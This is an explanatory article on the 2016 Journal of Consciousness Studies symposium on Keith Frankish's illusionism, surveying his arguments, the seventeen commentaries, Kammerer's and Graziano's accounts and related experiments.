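# The 2016 Journal of Consciousness Studies symposium on Keith Frankish's illusionism

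## What did Frankish claim, and who replied?

Illusionism, in the philosophy of mind, is the view that experiences only seem to have the felt qualities people commonly attribute to them. Keith Frankish's *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness* (2016) proposed the name and made a general case for the view. The article opened a special issue of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. Seventeen commentaries followed, some friendly and some not, and Frankish closed the issue with a reply.

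In the interview *Illusionism and Its Place in Contemporary Philosophy of Mind*, Frankish and Sklutová (2022) use the example of a cloudless sky to introduce felt qualities. Someone looks up and sees blue. A physicist studying the scene finds light and air, and a neuroscientist studying the viewer finds neurons firing, but neither finds the blue as the viewer experiences it. Many philosophers conclude that this blue is a private quality of the experience itself. They call such qualities phenomenal properties, and they call a creature phenomenally conscious if its experiences have them. Explaining how phenomenal consciousness comes to exist is what the philosopher David Chalmers calls the "hard problem".

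### Three options

Frankish compares the situation to psychokinesis, the supposed power to move objects by thought. Suppose some people appear to have it. Scientists could accept the power as real and overhaul physics to include psychic forces. They could accept it but explain it by a force they already know, such as electromagnetism. Or they could decide that nobody has the power and try to work out how the trick is done.

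Radical realists about consciousness hold that phenomenal properties exist and that science must change to accommodate them. Frankish says this group includes dualists, who think the mind is not physical, neutral monists, who think mind and matter both come from something that is neither, and "mysterians", who think the explanation of consciousness is beyond human understanding. Conservative realists agree that phenomenal properties exist but expect existing science, or a modest extension of it, to explain them. Most physicalists, who hold that everything is physical or realised in the physical, are conservative realists.

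Illusionists agree with the radicals that phenomenal properties would be anomalous, and with the conservatives that science needs no overhaul. They can hold both views because they deny that anything has these properties. They replace the hard problem with what Frankish calls the illusion problem, which is to explain why experiences seem to have phenomenal properties and why the illusion is so strong.

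Frankish gives two arguments against the radicals. He argues first that scientists should try modest moves before drastic ones, especially when the pressure for a drastic one comes from human introspection, the processes by which a mind represents its own states. The second argument is about causation. People ordinarily suppose that they avoid pain because of how it feels, but if every physical event has a sufficient physical cause, there is nothing left for a non-physical feel to cause. Some radicals answer that phenomenal properties are the inner nature of physical things and so take part in all causation. Frankish doubts that this works, and he thinks that even if it does, making all physical causation phenomenal is too much to accept.

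### Why weak illusionism is unstable

Conservative realists are the more interesting target because many of them already accept a kind of illusion. They say that phenomenal properties are real physical properties, which introspection misrepresents as having features such as privacy or ineffability (being impossible to put into words). Frankish calls this weak illusionism. On his own strong version, introspection misrepresents experiences as having phenomenal properties when they have none. When he writes "illusionism" without qualification, he means the strong version.

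To bring out the difference, Frankish introduces quasi-phenomenal properties. A quasi-phenomenal property is a physical property of an experience, perhaps a complicated and untidy one, that introspection typically misrepresents as phenomenal. Quasi-phenomenal redness, for example, is whatever physical property usually triggers the introspective representation of a reddish feel. The property itself is not reddish or "feely". In a 2012 paper Frankish had made the same distinctions using names modelled on soft drinks: "classic qualia" for phenomenal properties with all their traditional features, "diet qualia" for the weak illusionist's version, and "zero qualia" for quasi-phenomenal properties.

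Frankish argues against the diet version by considering a weak illusionist who says that the hurting of a pain is a certain brain property, and that introspection wrongly presents it as private, ineffable and so on. He asks what remains of the hurting without those features. If all that remains is a brain property that makes people judge that something hurts, then the weak illusionist has described a quasi-phenomenal property and should stop calling it phenomenal. Calling it phenomenal would be as misleading as saying that psychokinesis is real and then explaining that it consists in making audiences believe in it.

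Frankish thinks actual theories tend in this direction. For example, higher-order perception theories hold that an experience is conscious when the brain perceives its own sensory states. Frankish allows that a creature with this kind of inner perception might well get the sense that its experiences had an intrinsic quality. But he says this explains only the creature's sense of a quality, not the quality itself, so an illusionist could accept the whole account.

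Frankish challenges conservative realists to produce a concept of the phenomenal that is stronger than the quasi-phenomenal but still weak enough to be explained in ordinary physical terms. He doubts that anyone can. If he is right, only radical realism and strong illusionism remain.

This challenge falls short of a proof, and physicalists have at least one reply. They can say that phenomenal properties are identical to brain properties and accept an explanatory gap, the apparent failure of physical facts to explain why an experience feels as it does. Frankish concedes that this position is open, but remarks that others may prefer "an explicable illusion to an inexplicable reality".

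Tartaglia, in *What Is at Stake in Illusionism?*, thinks the argument succeeds. He argues that people grasp the idea of phenomenal red by contrasting it with the red of a flower, so trying to show that the phenomenal is physical is like trying to show that "square" and "circle" are two conceptions of one thing. Schwitzgebel, in *Phenomenal Consciousness, Defined and Defended as Innocently as I Can Manage*, reads the challenge as a dilemma between a concept too inflated to apply to anything and one so thin that it no longer captures the original subject. He believes a definition by examples can avoid both.

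Gorbachev (2023), in *The Result of Consistent Physicalism*, a review of the exchange, complains that Frankish never makes clear what a real phenomenal property would be. The complaint has some merit, because Frankish's argument needs a standard that weak illusionists fail to meet, and he mostly conveys it with words like "qualitative" and "feely", which a conservative realist may be happy to apply to a brain property. Frankish can answer that realists should explain what there is beyond the quasi-phenomenal, since they are the ones who claim it exists.

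### Two arguments for illusionism

Even if conservative realism fails, the choice among the remaining views is still open. Frankish offers two positive arguments for illusionism.

Frankish takes the first argument from Chalmers, who set it out in 1996 and acknowledged its force without accepting its conclusion. If someone could explain everything people say and believe about UFOs by causes unconnected with any UFO, that would be a good reason to discount the beliefs. A philosophical zombie would be physically identical to a human being but lack phenomenal consciousness. It would talk about its vivid inner life just as people do, with the same conviction, because the same brain processes would be at work. Even many anti-physicalists accept that those processes are enough to explain what people say and believe about their experiences. If so, Frankish concludes, the beliefs are no evidence that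 phenomenal properties exist.

The argument only threatens people who think phenomenal properties are non-physical. A conservative realist can reply that the properties are brain properties and help cause our beliefs about them. Anti-physicalists can also reply, though their answer requires them to assume more. They can say that people are directly acquainted with their experiences, in a way that does not depend on any representation that could be wrong, and that a zombie has no such evidence.

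The second argument does not assume that phenomenal properties are non-physical. Frankish argues that if a property resists physical explanation, or shows up from only one point of view, the simplest explanation is that it is illusory. Phenomenal properties appear to do both. Radical realists cite the explanatory gap and the apparent conceivability of zombies as reasons to expand our picture of the world. Frankish thinks the same facts support illusionism at least as well.

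Frankish argues that people can be wrong about their own phenomenal properties, as illusionism requires. A property can affect what someone thinks, remembers or reports only if the mind represents it. He imagines a "representational zombie", a creature that has phenomenal properties but no introspective representations of them. It could not notice them, remember them or respond to them emotionally. So our awareness of phenomenal properties, if there are any, depends on representations, which can be false. People cannot check these representations by introspecting harder, but they can check them externally by examining the brain, and this finds no phenomenal properties.

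Anomalies sometimes turn out to be real. Mercury's orbit departed from the predictions of Newtonian physics, and physicists eventually changed the physics. But any competent astronomer could measure Mercury's position, whereas each person's phenomenal properties are supposedly apparent to that person alone. Frankish's argument gets most of its force from this difference. He overreaches when he says that even a remote possibility of error about phenomenal consciousness supports a strong inference that we are in error, because the convenience of that conclusion doesn't make it likely. The inference requires the rival views to look very bad, so it depends on how well his earlier arguments against them worked. It also depends on his claim that all awareness of experience passes through representations, which several commentators reject.

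### What he does not deny

Frankish introduces an "inclusive" sense of "consciousness" to try to prevent a easy misreading of his view, that nobody is ever in pain. In this sense, conscious experiences are the states that philosophers describe as having phenomenal properties, whether or not the states really have them. Realists and illusionists can then agree that consciousness exists while disagreeing about its nature. He uses "experience" in a similarly neutral way, for the states that sensory systems directly produce.

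Frankish accepts the uncomfortable consequence that, if zombies lack only phenomenal consciousness, human beings are technically zombies. But philosophers usually describe zombies as creatures with nothing going on inside, and he rejects that description of us. On his account, people have an inner life because they are introspectively aware of their own states, even though that awareness misleads them.

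Frankish also doesn't want people to stop talking about how things feel. He compares such talk to a remark by a theatregoer, Lucy, who comes out of *King Lear* and says that Lear's anguish in the final scenes was heart-breaking. We may suppose there was no anguish on the stage, only an actor's words and gestures. Lucy has understood the play, and she is talking about a fictional agony rather than the words and gestures, which were not themselves heart-breaking. Frankish suggests that everyday talk about how experience feels also describes a fiction that matters to us, and that scientists can use it as a clue to what is happening in the brain.

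He acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect. Lucy knows she has been watching a play, while most people are like naive theatregoers who think the action is real. Critics also object that seeming to be in pain already hurts, which has no parallel in the theatre.

### The symposium

Frankish tried the paper out on some of his critics before he published it. He presented versions at the Open University, at the University of Crete and, in June 2014, on a "consciousness cruise" that Dmitry Volkoff organised with the Moscow Center for Consciousness Studies. The philosopher Jesse Prinz commented on it during the cruise. Frankish also thanks Philip Goff and Martine Nida-Rümelin, among others who heard these talks, and Chalmers for detailed comments on drafts. Prinz, Goff and Nida-Rümelin later wrote against him in the journal, but Chalmers did not contribute a commentary.

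The contents page from Imprint Academic, the journal's publisher, lists the seventeen commentaries alphabetically, from Balog to Tartaglia. In his reply, *Not Disillusioned*, Frankish (2016) sorts the commentators into advocates, explorers, sceptics and opponents, partly to make the reply easier to read. Imprint Academic reprinted the exchange in November 2017 as a book, Frankish's *Illusionism* (2017).

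The advocates offer further arguments for illusionism. Daniel Dennett, its best-known defender, argues that it should be the default theory of consciousness, which we should exhaust before trying anything more exotic. Jay Garfield finds a version of it in Buddhist philosophy. Georges Rey examines the source of our conviction that we are conscious in some special sense, and Amber Ross argues that realists struggle to make sense of mistakes about one's own phenomenal properties. Unlike the other advocates, James Tartaglia rejects physicalism.

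The explorers try to develop or test the view. François Kammerer asks why this illusion is so much harder to accept than any other. Derk Pereboom argues that illusionists need not define mental states purely by their causal roles. *Consciousness Engineered* (Graziano, 2016) presents a neuroscientific theory on which people claim to be conscious because the brain builds a simplified model of its own attention. Nicole Marinsek and Michael Gazzaniga bring in evidence from split-brain patients, in whom surgeons have cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain.

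Frankish's sceptics have very different reservations. Blackmore (2016), in *Delusions of consciousness*, is more concerned with false theories about consciousness, such as the belief in a continuous inner stream, than with phenomenal properties. Pete Mandik doubts that "phenomenal" has a clear enough meaning for anyone to be under an illusion about phenomenal properties. Humphrey (2016), in *Redder than Red*, denies that sensations are illusory. Schwitzgebel offers his innocent definition of phenomenal consciousness.

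The opponents defend phenomenal realism. In the terms of Frankish's article, Katalin Balog and Prinz are conservative realists, while Goff and Nida-Rümelin are radical realists. Balog, in *Illusionism's discontent*, describes Frankish's position as "conservative eliminativism", though he had chosen not to use the name "eliminativism" because it suggests that talk of phenomenal properties has no role at all.

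Several of these authors would dispute how Frankish classifies them. Schwitzgebel explicitly calls himself a phenomenal realist, which puts him with the opponents on the central question. Mandik agrees with the advocates that there are no phenomenal properties. Blackmore describes her aims as broadly illusionist and thinks the illusionist research programme may be the only one worth pursuing, but she is not quite an illusionist in Frankish's sense. As Frankish points out, Goff criticises one of the motives for illusionism rather than attacking the theory directly. Humphrey is the hardest to place. The publisher's description of the 2017 book lists him among the theory's leading defenders, Frankish's reply lists him as a sceptic, and he prefers to call himself a realist, or a "surrealist". Frankish suspects that he is "still an illusionist at heart".

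## How could the feeling of experience be an illusion?

Dennett argues that people who study consciousness should treat illusionism as the default theory and investigate it first. When a magician appears to saw an assistant in half, the audience looks for a trick before it questions what it knows about biology. He thinks this order makes sense especially because the more exotic theories make few empirical predictions, if any. He also warns against assuming that anyone can list the right questions and options before the detailed empirical work begins. Frankish agrees, and admits that parts of his own article may have suggested otherwise.

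Many philosophers reply that Dennett's rule doesn't apply to the feeling of experience. They say the feeling is what a theory of consciousness has to explain, so denying it means discarding the data. Frankish answers that this begs the question, because both sides accept that consciousness exists in his inclusive sense and disagree about whether it involves phenomenal properties. He concedes that illusionists can so far offer only vague sketches of how the illusion arises, but he thinks the rational policy is to pursue the research and see whether the realist intuition weakens.

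This is a fair answer to anyone who treats phenomenal properties as an agreed starting point, but it doesn't quite make illusionism the default. Illusionism should be the default only if our intuition that we have phenomenal properties is weak evidence that we do, and realists think it is strong evidence.

### When the appearance is the reality

John Searle had made a sharper version of the objection in 1997. A straight stick can look bent in water, so how it looks can differ from how it is. Searle denies that this can happen with consciousness. If it seems to someone exactly as if they are having conscious experiences, he argues, then they are having them.

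In his opening article, Frankish replies that "seems" is ambiguous. Suppose it seems to someone that they are having an experience with a greenish feel. This could mean that they are having an inner experience that feels greenish, in which case the greenish feel is real. But illusionists mean that the person's introspection represents them as having a greenish experience. Introspection could do that even if no greenish feel exists, just as a sentence can describe a unicorn even though unicorns don't exist.

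Searle's defenders can say that a representation would have to be greenish itself to create the impression of greenishness. Frankish denies this because he thinks that causes and functions in the brain determine what an introspective representation is about, and that none of these need have a feel. He acknowledges that illusionists need to provide a theory of how this works, and offers a sketch. People may have a general idea of a simple, inner, immediately known quality, and combine it with an ability to recognise particular sensory states when they occur. They would then be like a credulous guest at a séance who says "that kind of ectoplasm" while picking out something that isn't ectoplasm, perhaps a piece of muslin.

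Frankish also considers a version of the objection based on how cautious a report can be. Someone who doubts that there is a green patch on the wall can say instead that there seems to be one, but they can't then fall back on saying that there seems to seem to be one. Frankish grants that we have no everyday procedure for correcting a report of how things seem, but he denies that this makes the speaker infallible about their own mind. Following Dennett, he suggests that the speaker's authority may be like a novelist's authority over a story.

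An illusion also seems to need an audience, and a conscious audience would bring back the phenomenal consciousness that illusionists wanted to remove. Frankish answers that the brain needs no inner spectator. Once the brain has produced an introspective representation, many unintelligent subsystems can share the work of reacting to it, including being impressed by it. The only audience is the whole organism, or at least its nervous system.

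### Kammerer's diagnosis

Kammerer's commentary holds that illusionists have to explain why their view can seem to make no sense even to someone who understands it. As Frankish summarises it, Kammerer's explanation starts from the idea that introspection relies on an innate theory of mind, which people use without being able to state it. According to this theory, we learn about the world by having experiences, and the properties of an experience determine how the world appears to us.

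In the same theory, a person has a fallacious experience of a snake when there is no snake but they are mentally affected just as they would be in a veridical (accurate) experience of one.

If the snake is replaced with a pain, a fallacious experience would affect someone just as a veridical experience of a pain does, but without there being a pain. But a veridical experience of a pain requires a pain, so anyone affected in that way has one. The supposed illusion therefore requires the pain to be both present and absent.

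If Kammerer is right, people who try to imagine illusionism with their everyday concept of illusion will always run into this contradiction. Illusionism could still be true, because illusionists can use a technical concept instead. They can define an illusion as a false mental representation that arises systematically in certain circumstances and persists whatever the person believes. Under this definition, a person can have an illusion of pain without contradiction, because it is only a false representation of a pain.

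The diagnosis doesn't show that illusionism is true, as Frankish notes, and realists will say that phenomenal properties aren't illusory even in the technical sense, because we are directly acquainted with them. Frankish suggests that Kammerer might extend his strategy and argue that the idea of acquaintance also comes from the innate theory. The argument itself also doesn't establish that people have this innate theory.

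In *Can you believe it?*, Kammerer named the "illusion meta-problem", the part of the illusion problem that concerns why illusionism itself seems so implausible, even absurd. He thinks solving it would help illusionists defend their theory. If the theory predicts that people will find it absurd whether or not it is true, its apparent absurdity should not count against it when there are good independent reasons to accept it.

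In *The illusion of conscious experience*, Kammerer (2019) explains why he thinks this illusion is unlike others. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal. People can measure the lines and accept that their eyes mislead them, even though the lines still look unequal. Kammerer is extremely confident that he has two hands, but he can easily imagine that he is hallucinating them. He finds it far harder to imagine that he seems to be having an experience of red but isn't having one, so the strength of a belief doesn't explain why this illusion is different.

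He distinguishes this from simply misjudging an experience. In an example from earlier philosophers, members of a fraternity blindfold a student and tell him that a razor is about to cut his throat. They touch his throat with an icicle, and for a moment he judges that he is in pain. We can make sense of that mistake, but it is much harder to understand how everything could appear to the student just as if he were in pain when he isn't.

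The 2019 paper also changes the explanation. Kammerer thought his earlier rule about fallacious experience could look arbitrary, so he derived the same result from a more general principle of resemblance. He proposes that our innate theory treats an experience as an inner state that makes something appear to us by resembling it more than any of our other possible inner states does. On this theory, someone who seems to see a red rose is in the inner state that most resembles a red rose being in front of them, and they can be in that state when there is no rose.

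But suppose that what appears to Julie is her own experience of a red rose. The inner state that most resembles this experience is the experience itself, so the innate theory implies that if Julie seems to have the experience, she has it. It also implies the converse, that if she has the experience, she seems to have it. Philosophers since Descartes have often held both beliefs, and Kammerer thinks the new version has the advantage of predicting the second as well as the first.

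He accepts the odd consequence that, in the everyday sense of "seem", it doesn't seem to us that we are phenomenally conscious, because that kind of seeming would require phenomenal consciousness. It seems so only in the technical sense that we are disposed to believe it, and other knowledge can't remove that disposition.

Kammerer offers this as a possible explanation of the sense of absurdity, and he presents no experiments to support it. He points out that philosophers from Aristotle and Epicurus onwards have explained perception by resemblance, which suggests that the idea comes naturally. That is weak evidence for an innate mechanism, since philosophers also learn from one another. A realist could also accept the whole psychological account. As Kammerer says, his theory of our concepts is neutral about whether phenomenal consciousness exists, and he has to add the denial separately.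 His account does give illusionists a reason to discount the charge of incoherence.

Derk Pereboom has a different answer to the complaint that an illusion of pain would already hurt. He suggests that introspection misrepresents the illusion too, so its apparent feel is a further illusion. This need not start an endless series, because we don't have to represent the further illusion as well. Frankish thinks the position is coherent but puzzling. He asks why a representation of an experience should feel like the experience, and suspects that Kammerer's innate theory already explains why we expect it to. Pereboom also argues that quasi-phenomenal properties might consist partly in intrinsic properties that underlie the causal powers of physical things. Frankish sees no need for this, since illusionists can say that experience seems intrinsic because we misrepresent it.

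### Graziano's robot

These replies defend the possibility of an illusion without explaining how a brain would produce one. Prinz thinks explaining this is as hard as solving the original problem. Graziano, a neuroscientist at Princeton, gives a worked example by imagining how to build a robot that looks at an apple and claims to be conscious of it.

In the first stage, the engineers give the robot a model of the apple, which is a constantly updated set of information about the apple's shape, colour, size and location. The model is simplified, like every model in a brain. In the second stage, they add a language system that can search the model and answer questions. If someone asks what is there, the robot can now answer that there is a red, round apple. But if someone asks whether it is aware of the apple, it can't answer, because it has no information about awareness or about itself.

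The third stage adds a model of the robot itself, including its body, history and personality. The robot can now say how tall it is and that it grew up in Buffalo, but it still can't answer questions about the mental relationship between itself and the apple.

In the fourth stage, the engineers add a model of the robot's attention. Graziano uses "attention" to mean the process by which a brain strengthens some signals at the expense of others and processes them more deeply. A person can shift it from a page to a noise in the yard without moving their eyes. He calls the brain's model of this process the attention schema, by analogy with the body schema, the model of the body that helps control movement. A useful model would describe attention as something that takes hold of things, enables the robot to react to them, and happens inside the robot, where others can't directly observe it. The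 model would leave out neurons and competing signals, because the robot doesn't need those details to control its attention.

When the robot is asked again about its relationship to the apple, it reports a "mental possession" of it. When asked for the physical properties of this possession, it searches its model and finds none, so it says that the possession is an essence inside it that has no physical properties and lets its mind seize the apple's colour and shape. The robot is describing a physical process, but the description sounds magical because the model leaves out the mechanism. The robot will get the same answer however often it introspects. Graziano thinks that human brains work in much the same way, and that language isn't essential. A rat could have the same basic models without being able to talk about them.

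Graziano (2024), in *Illusionism Big and Small*, adds an argument that any theory of consciousness needs something like this model. Philosophers usually ask how neurons could produce a feeling, but Graziano asks how the feeling could then affect neurons so precisely that a person comes to believe in it and talk about it. Neurons would need a way to detect the feeling, as cells in the retina detect light, and nobody has found one. Like Frankish's argument about causation, this is a strong argument against a non-physical feeling but does not affect conservative realism.

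The robot makes it easier to see how a machine could sincerely report a non-physical inner life. Kammerer accepts that the theory explains why we seem to be conscious, but argues that it doesn't solve the illusion meta-problem. The visual system also has built-in models that mislead us, but people can accept that they misperceive the Müller-Lyer lines without feeling that they have contradicted themselves. A simplified model of attention would explain the robot's report, but something more, perhaps a theory of mind like the one Kammerer describes, would have to explain why the robot couldn't make sense of being wrong.

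### Attention without awareness

Unlike most of the proposals in the symposium, the attention schema theory makes predictions that psychologists can test. A person who loses track of an arm's position, perhaps under anaesthetic, can still move the arm, but less steadily. If awareness is the brain's model of attention, attention to something a person isn't aware of should also be less steady.

Webb, Kean and Graziano (2016), in *Effects of Awareness on the Control of Attention*, tested this on 75 people. On two thirds of the trials, a white spot flashed to the left or right of the centre of a screen for about 50 milliseconds. Rings then appeared on both sides, either immediately, to hide the spot, or about 50 milliseconds later, to leave it visible. Participants reported seeing the spot on 30% of the trials with immediate rings and 80% of those with delayed rings.

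Next, a slightly tilted line appeared on one side, and participants pressed a key to say which way it leaned. If the spot had drawn their attention, they would respond faster to a line on the same side than to one on the other side. The difference between the two response times measured how much attention the spot had attracted.

The spot drew attention whether or not people were aware of it. The overall amount of attention did not differ significantly between the two cases, but its pattern over time did (p = 0.02). The researchers measured attention at five moments, from about 165 to 590 milliseconds after the spot appeared. Attention stayed fairly level on the trials designed to reveal the spot, but rose and fell on the trials designed to hide it, where it was higher at 270 milliseconds than on the other trials. The same pattern appeared when the researchers kept only the trials on which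 participants' reports matched the design.

Webb and colleagues tested each participant at only one of the five moments, because testing everyone at all five would have taken about seven and a half hours per person. They therefore found the unsteadiness by comparing groups of 15 people, without tracking any one person's attention over time. The same groups had fairly similar results when they could see the spot, so ordinary differences between the groups are less likely to explain the finding.

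Two further experiments in the same paper also matched the theory's predictions. In one, the spot no longer mattered to the task, and people suppressed attention to it about half a second later, but only on the trials designed to let them see it. Webb and colleagues say that none of these results prove the theory, since other explanations may fit them. Graziano also cites experiments by Schurger and colleagues, who found that the brain's representation of a visual stimulus was steadier when people were aware of it.

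Wilterson, Kemper and colleagues in the Princeton group continued this work in *Attention control and the attention schema theory of consciousness*, studying both the attention that a stimulus draws and the attention that a person directs. By 2024 Graziano was presenting the theory less as a rival to other scientific accounts than as one view of something they share. He argues that it converges with illusionist versions of two other theories, one that links consciousness to integrating information and another that links it to broadcasting information across the brain.

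Even many successful predictions would not settle the philosophical dispute, because the experiments concern whether awareness helps to control attention. A realist who thinks that awareness has a real feel and helps to control attention could accept every result.

### Other sources of the illusion

Nicole Marinsek and Michael Gazzaniga ask whether illusionism can account for split-brain patients, whose two hemispheres can each behave like a separate conscious mind. If consciousness is an introspective illusion, each hemisphere must be able to introspect and experience the illusion, and they tentatively conclude from the experiments that each can. They suggest that even an ordinary brain may produce many separate illusions, and Frankish welcomes this idea.

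Jay Garfield traces belief in phenomenal properties to a confusion between the properties of external objects and those of the senses we use to perceive them. He finds a related idea in the Buddhist philosopher Vasubandhu, who held that dividing experience into subjective and objective sides is a mistake. Frankish thinks this helps answer the charge that only blind worship of science could lead someone to illusionism, since Vasubandhu wrote long before modern science.

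Georges Rey separates weak consciousness, which consists of computational processes of attention and inner awareness, from strong consciousness, which requires some further condition that nobody can specify or test for. He notes that we are as sure of other people's strong consciousness as of our own, which suggests that we apply the concept in response to behaviour as well as introspection.

Frankish thinks humanoid robots may lead people to revise or replace this concept. He expects people who deal with a robot that has weak consciousness and behaves much as humans do to feel strongly that it is conscious in the strong sense. When they think about how engineers built it, they will feel just as strongly that it isn't. Graziano describes a milder version of this conflict at a ventriloquist's show, where the audience perceives awareness in a puppet while knowing that it has none. He thinks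 people use the same kind of model to attribute awareness to others as to themselves, and that the model works automatically, whatever they know about the puppet.

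## Is "illusion" the right word, and what exactly is denied?

Some of the people closest to Frankish's view dislike its name. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey had proposed an openly illusionist theory in 2011. In this theory, animals respond to stimuli with expressive reactions, which moved inside the brain during evolution and now form complicated feedback loops with incoming sensory signals. When the brain monitors these loops, they appear to have strange qualities, which creates the illusion of a magical inner world. By May 2015 Humphrey was looking for a different comparison, and in *Think of Consciousness as Art Created by the Brain* (2015) he suggested that subjective experience may be more like art than illusion.

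Humphrey gives two reasons for dropping the word "illusion". The first is a tactical reason: people who hear that consciousness is an illusion tend to ignore or ridicule whoever said it, so the label is "bad politics". The second is that sensations represent something real. When a thorn pierces someone's skin, the sensation represents where and when it happened, and also how the person feels about it. Humphrey thinks the sensation can't be wrong about that feeling. If it represents someone as feeling a certain way about the thorn, then they do feel that way, and he finds the idea of experiencing a feel that doesn't exist "absurd". He prefers to call his view "surrealism". Marcinčinová (2024), in *Phenomenal Consciousness as an Evolutionary Invention*, traces the word to Picasso, who used "surreal" for a resemblance that is more real than reality.

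Frankish sees two ways to read Humphrey's position. Humphrey may mean that sensations represent our evaluative responses to stimuli, which are real and important. An illusionist can agree and add that sensations misrepresent these responses as simple feels, when they are complex patterns of neural activity. The distortion may even be necessary for sensations to affect us as they do, just as a pile of sociological reports about parents and children wouldn't affect anyone the way *King Lear* does. Or Humphrey may mean that representing a feel creates the feel as a further property. That would make him a realist, and he does at one point call phenomenal properties an "inherent feature" of brain activity.

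Frankish favours the illusionist reading of Humphrey. When Humphrey defends the reality of sensations, he mostly defends the reality of our relation to stimuli, whereas philosophers usually describe phenomenal properties as non-relational. A feel that "arises with the representation" could be real only for the subject, as part of the inner world the brain represents. The comparison with surrealist paintings also fits illusionism, since those paintings distort what they depict.

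This reading doesn't fit everything Humphrey wrote in 2016. In the abstract of *Redder than Red*, he insists that our relationship to the stimulus "is not being misrepresented as something it is not", but the illusionist reading requires misrepresentation. His later work fits Frankish's reading better. Marcinčinová quotes him calling phenomenal consciousness "a fantasy, conjured by the brain" in 2020, and arguing in 2023 that sensory feelings can have whatever properties evolution selected as suitable for describing a subjective state, including non-physical ones. He still refuses to call these properties illusory. But if the brain describes its states as non-physical and they are physical, the description is false, even if it is useful. Frankish's illusionism requires no more than that, and Marcinčinová also thinks the two views are compatible.

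Humphrey now prefers the word "invention", because he is mainly interested in what phenomenal consciousness does for us. He thinks it makes people value their lives. One of his examples is H.D., who had been blind since childhood and partly regained her sight after eye surgery in her twenties, although her visual cortex no longer worked. She could recognise objects around her but insisted that she was still blind, and she became depressed. Humphrey thinks she had recovered the ability to detect objects but not visual sensation. The case suggests that sensation matters to people, but not that it has phenomenal properties, since an illusionist can say that H.D. lacked the inner representations that make other people's vision seem to have such properties.

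Frankish admits that "illusionism" has unwelcome connotations, but thinks any one-word label would, and jokes that "magicism" would be worse. He wants to keep the word as long as many scientists and philosophers still assume that there are phenomenal properties to explain. He sees no point in mincing words: "we don't have phenomenal properties, only representations of them". Humphrey's worry proved reasonable, though. In IAI's *The demystification of consciousness*, Frankish concedes that interviews with him have appeared under titles suggesting that he thinks nobody is conscious. In *The Ethical Implications of Illusionism* (2024), he was still answering critics who took illusionists to deny consciousness itself.

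### Caricature and mistake

Graziano also objected to the name in 2016, although his attention schema theory fits illusionism well. He argued that "illusion" suggests that nothing is there and that introspection is simply wrong. But attention is real, and the brain's model of it is well suited to monitoring and controlling it. Graziano therefore called consciousness "a useful caricature of something real and mechanistic".

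Frankish thought this was an excellent point and responded by distinguishing two uses of "illusion". Illusionists sometimes use the word for an introspective representation, such as Graziano's model of attention. Such a representation may be very distorted and still carry valuable information, just as desktop icons help people use a computer without showing them how it works. At other times illusionists mean the mistaken judgment that we are acquainted with an inner world of intrinsic phenomenal properties. Frankish thinks that "caricature" may be a better word for the representation, but that the judgment really is an illusion. Even the judgment may be useful, because believing that our inner lives are special may help us psychologically and socially.

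The distinction doesn't settle how much of the error is in the representation itself. Graziano's robot says that its grip on the apple has no physical properties because its model doesn't mention any. A model that leaves out the mechanism is incomplete, but it is false only if it represents the mechanism as absent. If human introspection only leaves things out, the whole mistake is in what people conclude from it. Kammerer (2019) takes up a similar question in *How Rich is the Illusion of Consciousness?*, asking whether the illusion is "rich", meaning that the mind has an incorrect representation that its other knowledge can't correct, or a thinner, "sparse" kind.

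Graziano has since accepted the label, and in a 2024 article dedicated to Dennett he described his theory as the only one in cognitive neuroscience, to his knowledge, that is "overtly illusionist". But he uses the word more broadly than Frankish does, to mean a framework in which consciousness is not exactly what we think it is. He complains that scholars tend to consider only the most extreme forms of illusionism. By his definition, the weak illusionists whom Frankish counts as realists are illusionists too.

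### Is there anything definite to deny?

Pete Mandik agrees with Frankish that nothing has phenomenal properties, but he doubts that anyone is under the illusion that something does. In *Meta-Illusionism and Qualia Quietism*, Mandik (2016) argues first that "phenomenal" has no clear content. Philosophers explain it with other technical terms, such as "qualitative", "feely" and "what-it's-like", and explain those in terms of one another. Ordinary uses of these words don't make it clearer. The everyday verb "feel" covers textures and temperatures, but not the difference between seeing blue and seeing green. Pop stars sing about knowing what it's like to fall in love, but this is little evidence that they attribute a special kind of property to their mental states.

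A radical realist can at least invite people to look inward and notice properties "like that". Mandik points out that illusionists can't do this, because they believe no such properties exist. Illusionists could say they mean whatever radical realists mean, but without a shared definition the realists may not all mean the same thing.

Frankish had already discussed how a representation could be about phenomenal properties if there aren't any. Mandik objects that illusionists still need to say what "phenomenal" means, which is a separate task. Saying that a mental representation is about cows, for example, is different from explaining how it comes to be about cows rather than horses.

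Frankish sometimes describes phenomenal properties in plainer terms, as "anomalous" or "magical". Mandik replies that few people would say this of their own experiences. He reserves "illusion" for cases in which an easily conveyed stimulus or scenario reliably misleads people, as the Müller-Lyer lines do. The belief that 1 is a prime number is a common mistake but not an illusion, because no such scenario produces it. When Mandik looks at an expanse of green and attends to his experience, it doesn't seem to him to violate any law of nature. He thinks people need a good deal of philosophy before their experiences strike them as anomalous. He recommends "qualia quietism", neither affirming nor denying that phenomenal properties exist.

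Frankish answers that people learn the concept of phenomenal properties through a "language game", a shared practice that gives a word its use. They think about how pain feels or coffee smells. They ask where the colour of an after-image is, hear that science locates colours "in" us, and imagine zombies, or people whose colour experiences are swapped. They also learn theoretical claims, such as that phenomenal properties are private and intrinsic. Many non-philosophers know some of these moves, and children invent some themselves. Frankish doesn't claim that the resulting concept is fully coherent, but he thinks it has enough content for someone to deny that it applies to anything.

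Frankish also thinks that, once people have learned the game, a little reflection reliably leads them to believe in phenomenal properties and to see a hard problem. He compares this to the Monty Hall problem, which Mandik himself mentions as a possible cognitive illusion. A game-show contestant chooses one of three doors, knowing that one hides a car and the others hide goats. The host opens one of the other two doors to reveal a goat and offers a switch. Switching raises the chance of winning the car from 1/3 to 2/3, but most people think it makes no difference. Frankish points out that nobody can make this mistake without some grasp of probability, so an illusion can depend on prior learning.

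Frankish's reply only partly answers Mandik. The rules of the game show don't include the wrong answer, which people supply themselves, whereas Frankish's language game includes the claims that phenomenal properties are private, intrinsic and so on. People who learn it may simply be learning a false theory, as they might learn that 1 is prime. His remark about children is more helpful, because a child who invents the puzzle about colours hasn't picked it up from philosophers. But he gives no evidence of how common this is, or of how people with no philosophical training describe their experiences, though psychologists could study both.

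Frankish thinks quietism is poor therapy. He compares it to a sketch in which Bob Newhart plays a psychiatrist whose only advice to a patient is "Stop it!" People slip easily into dualist ways of thinking, and Frankish wants to explain why.

### Being wrong about one's own experience

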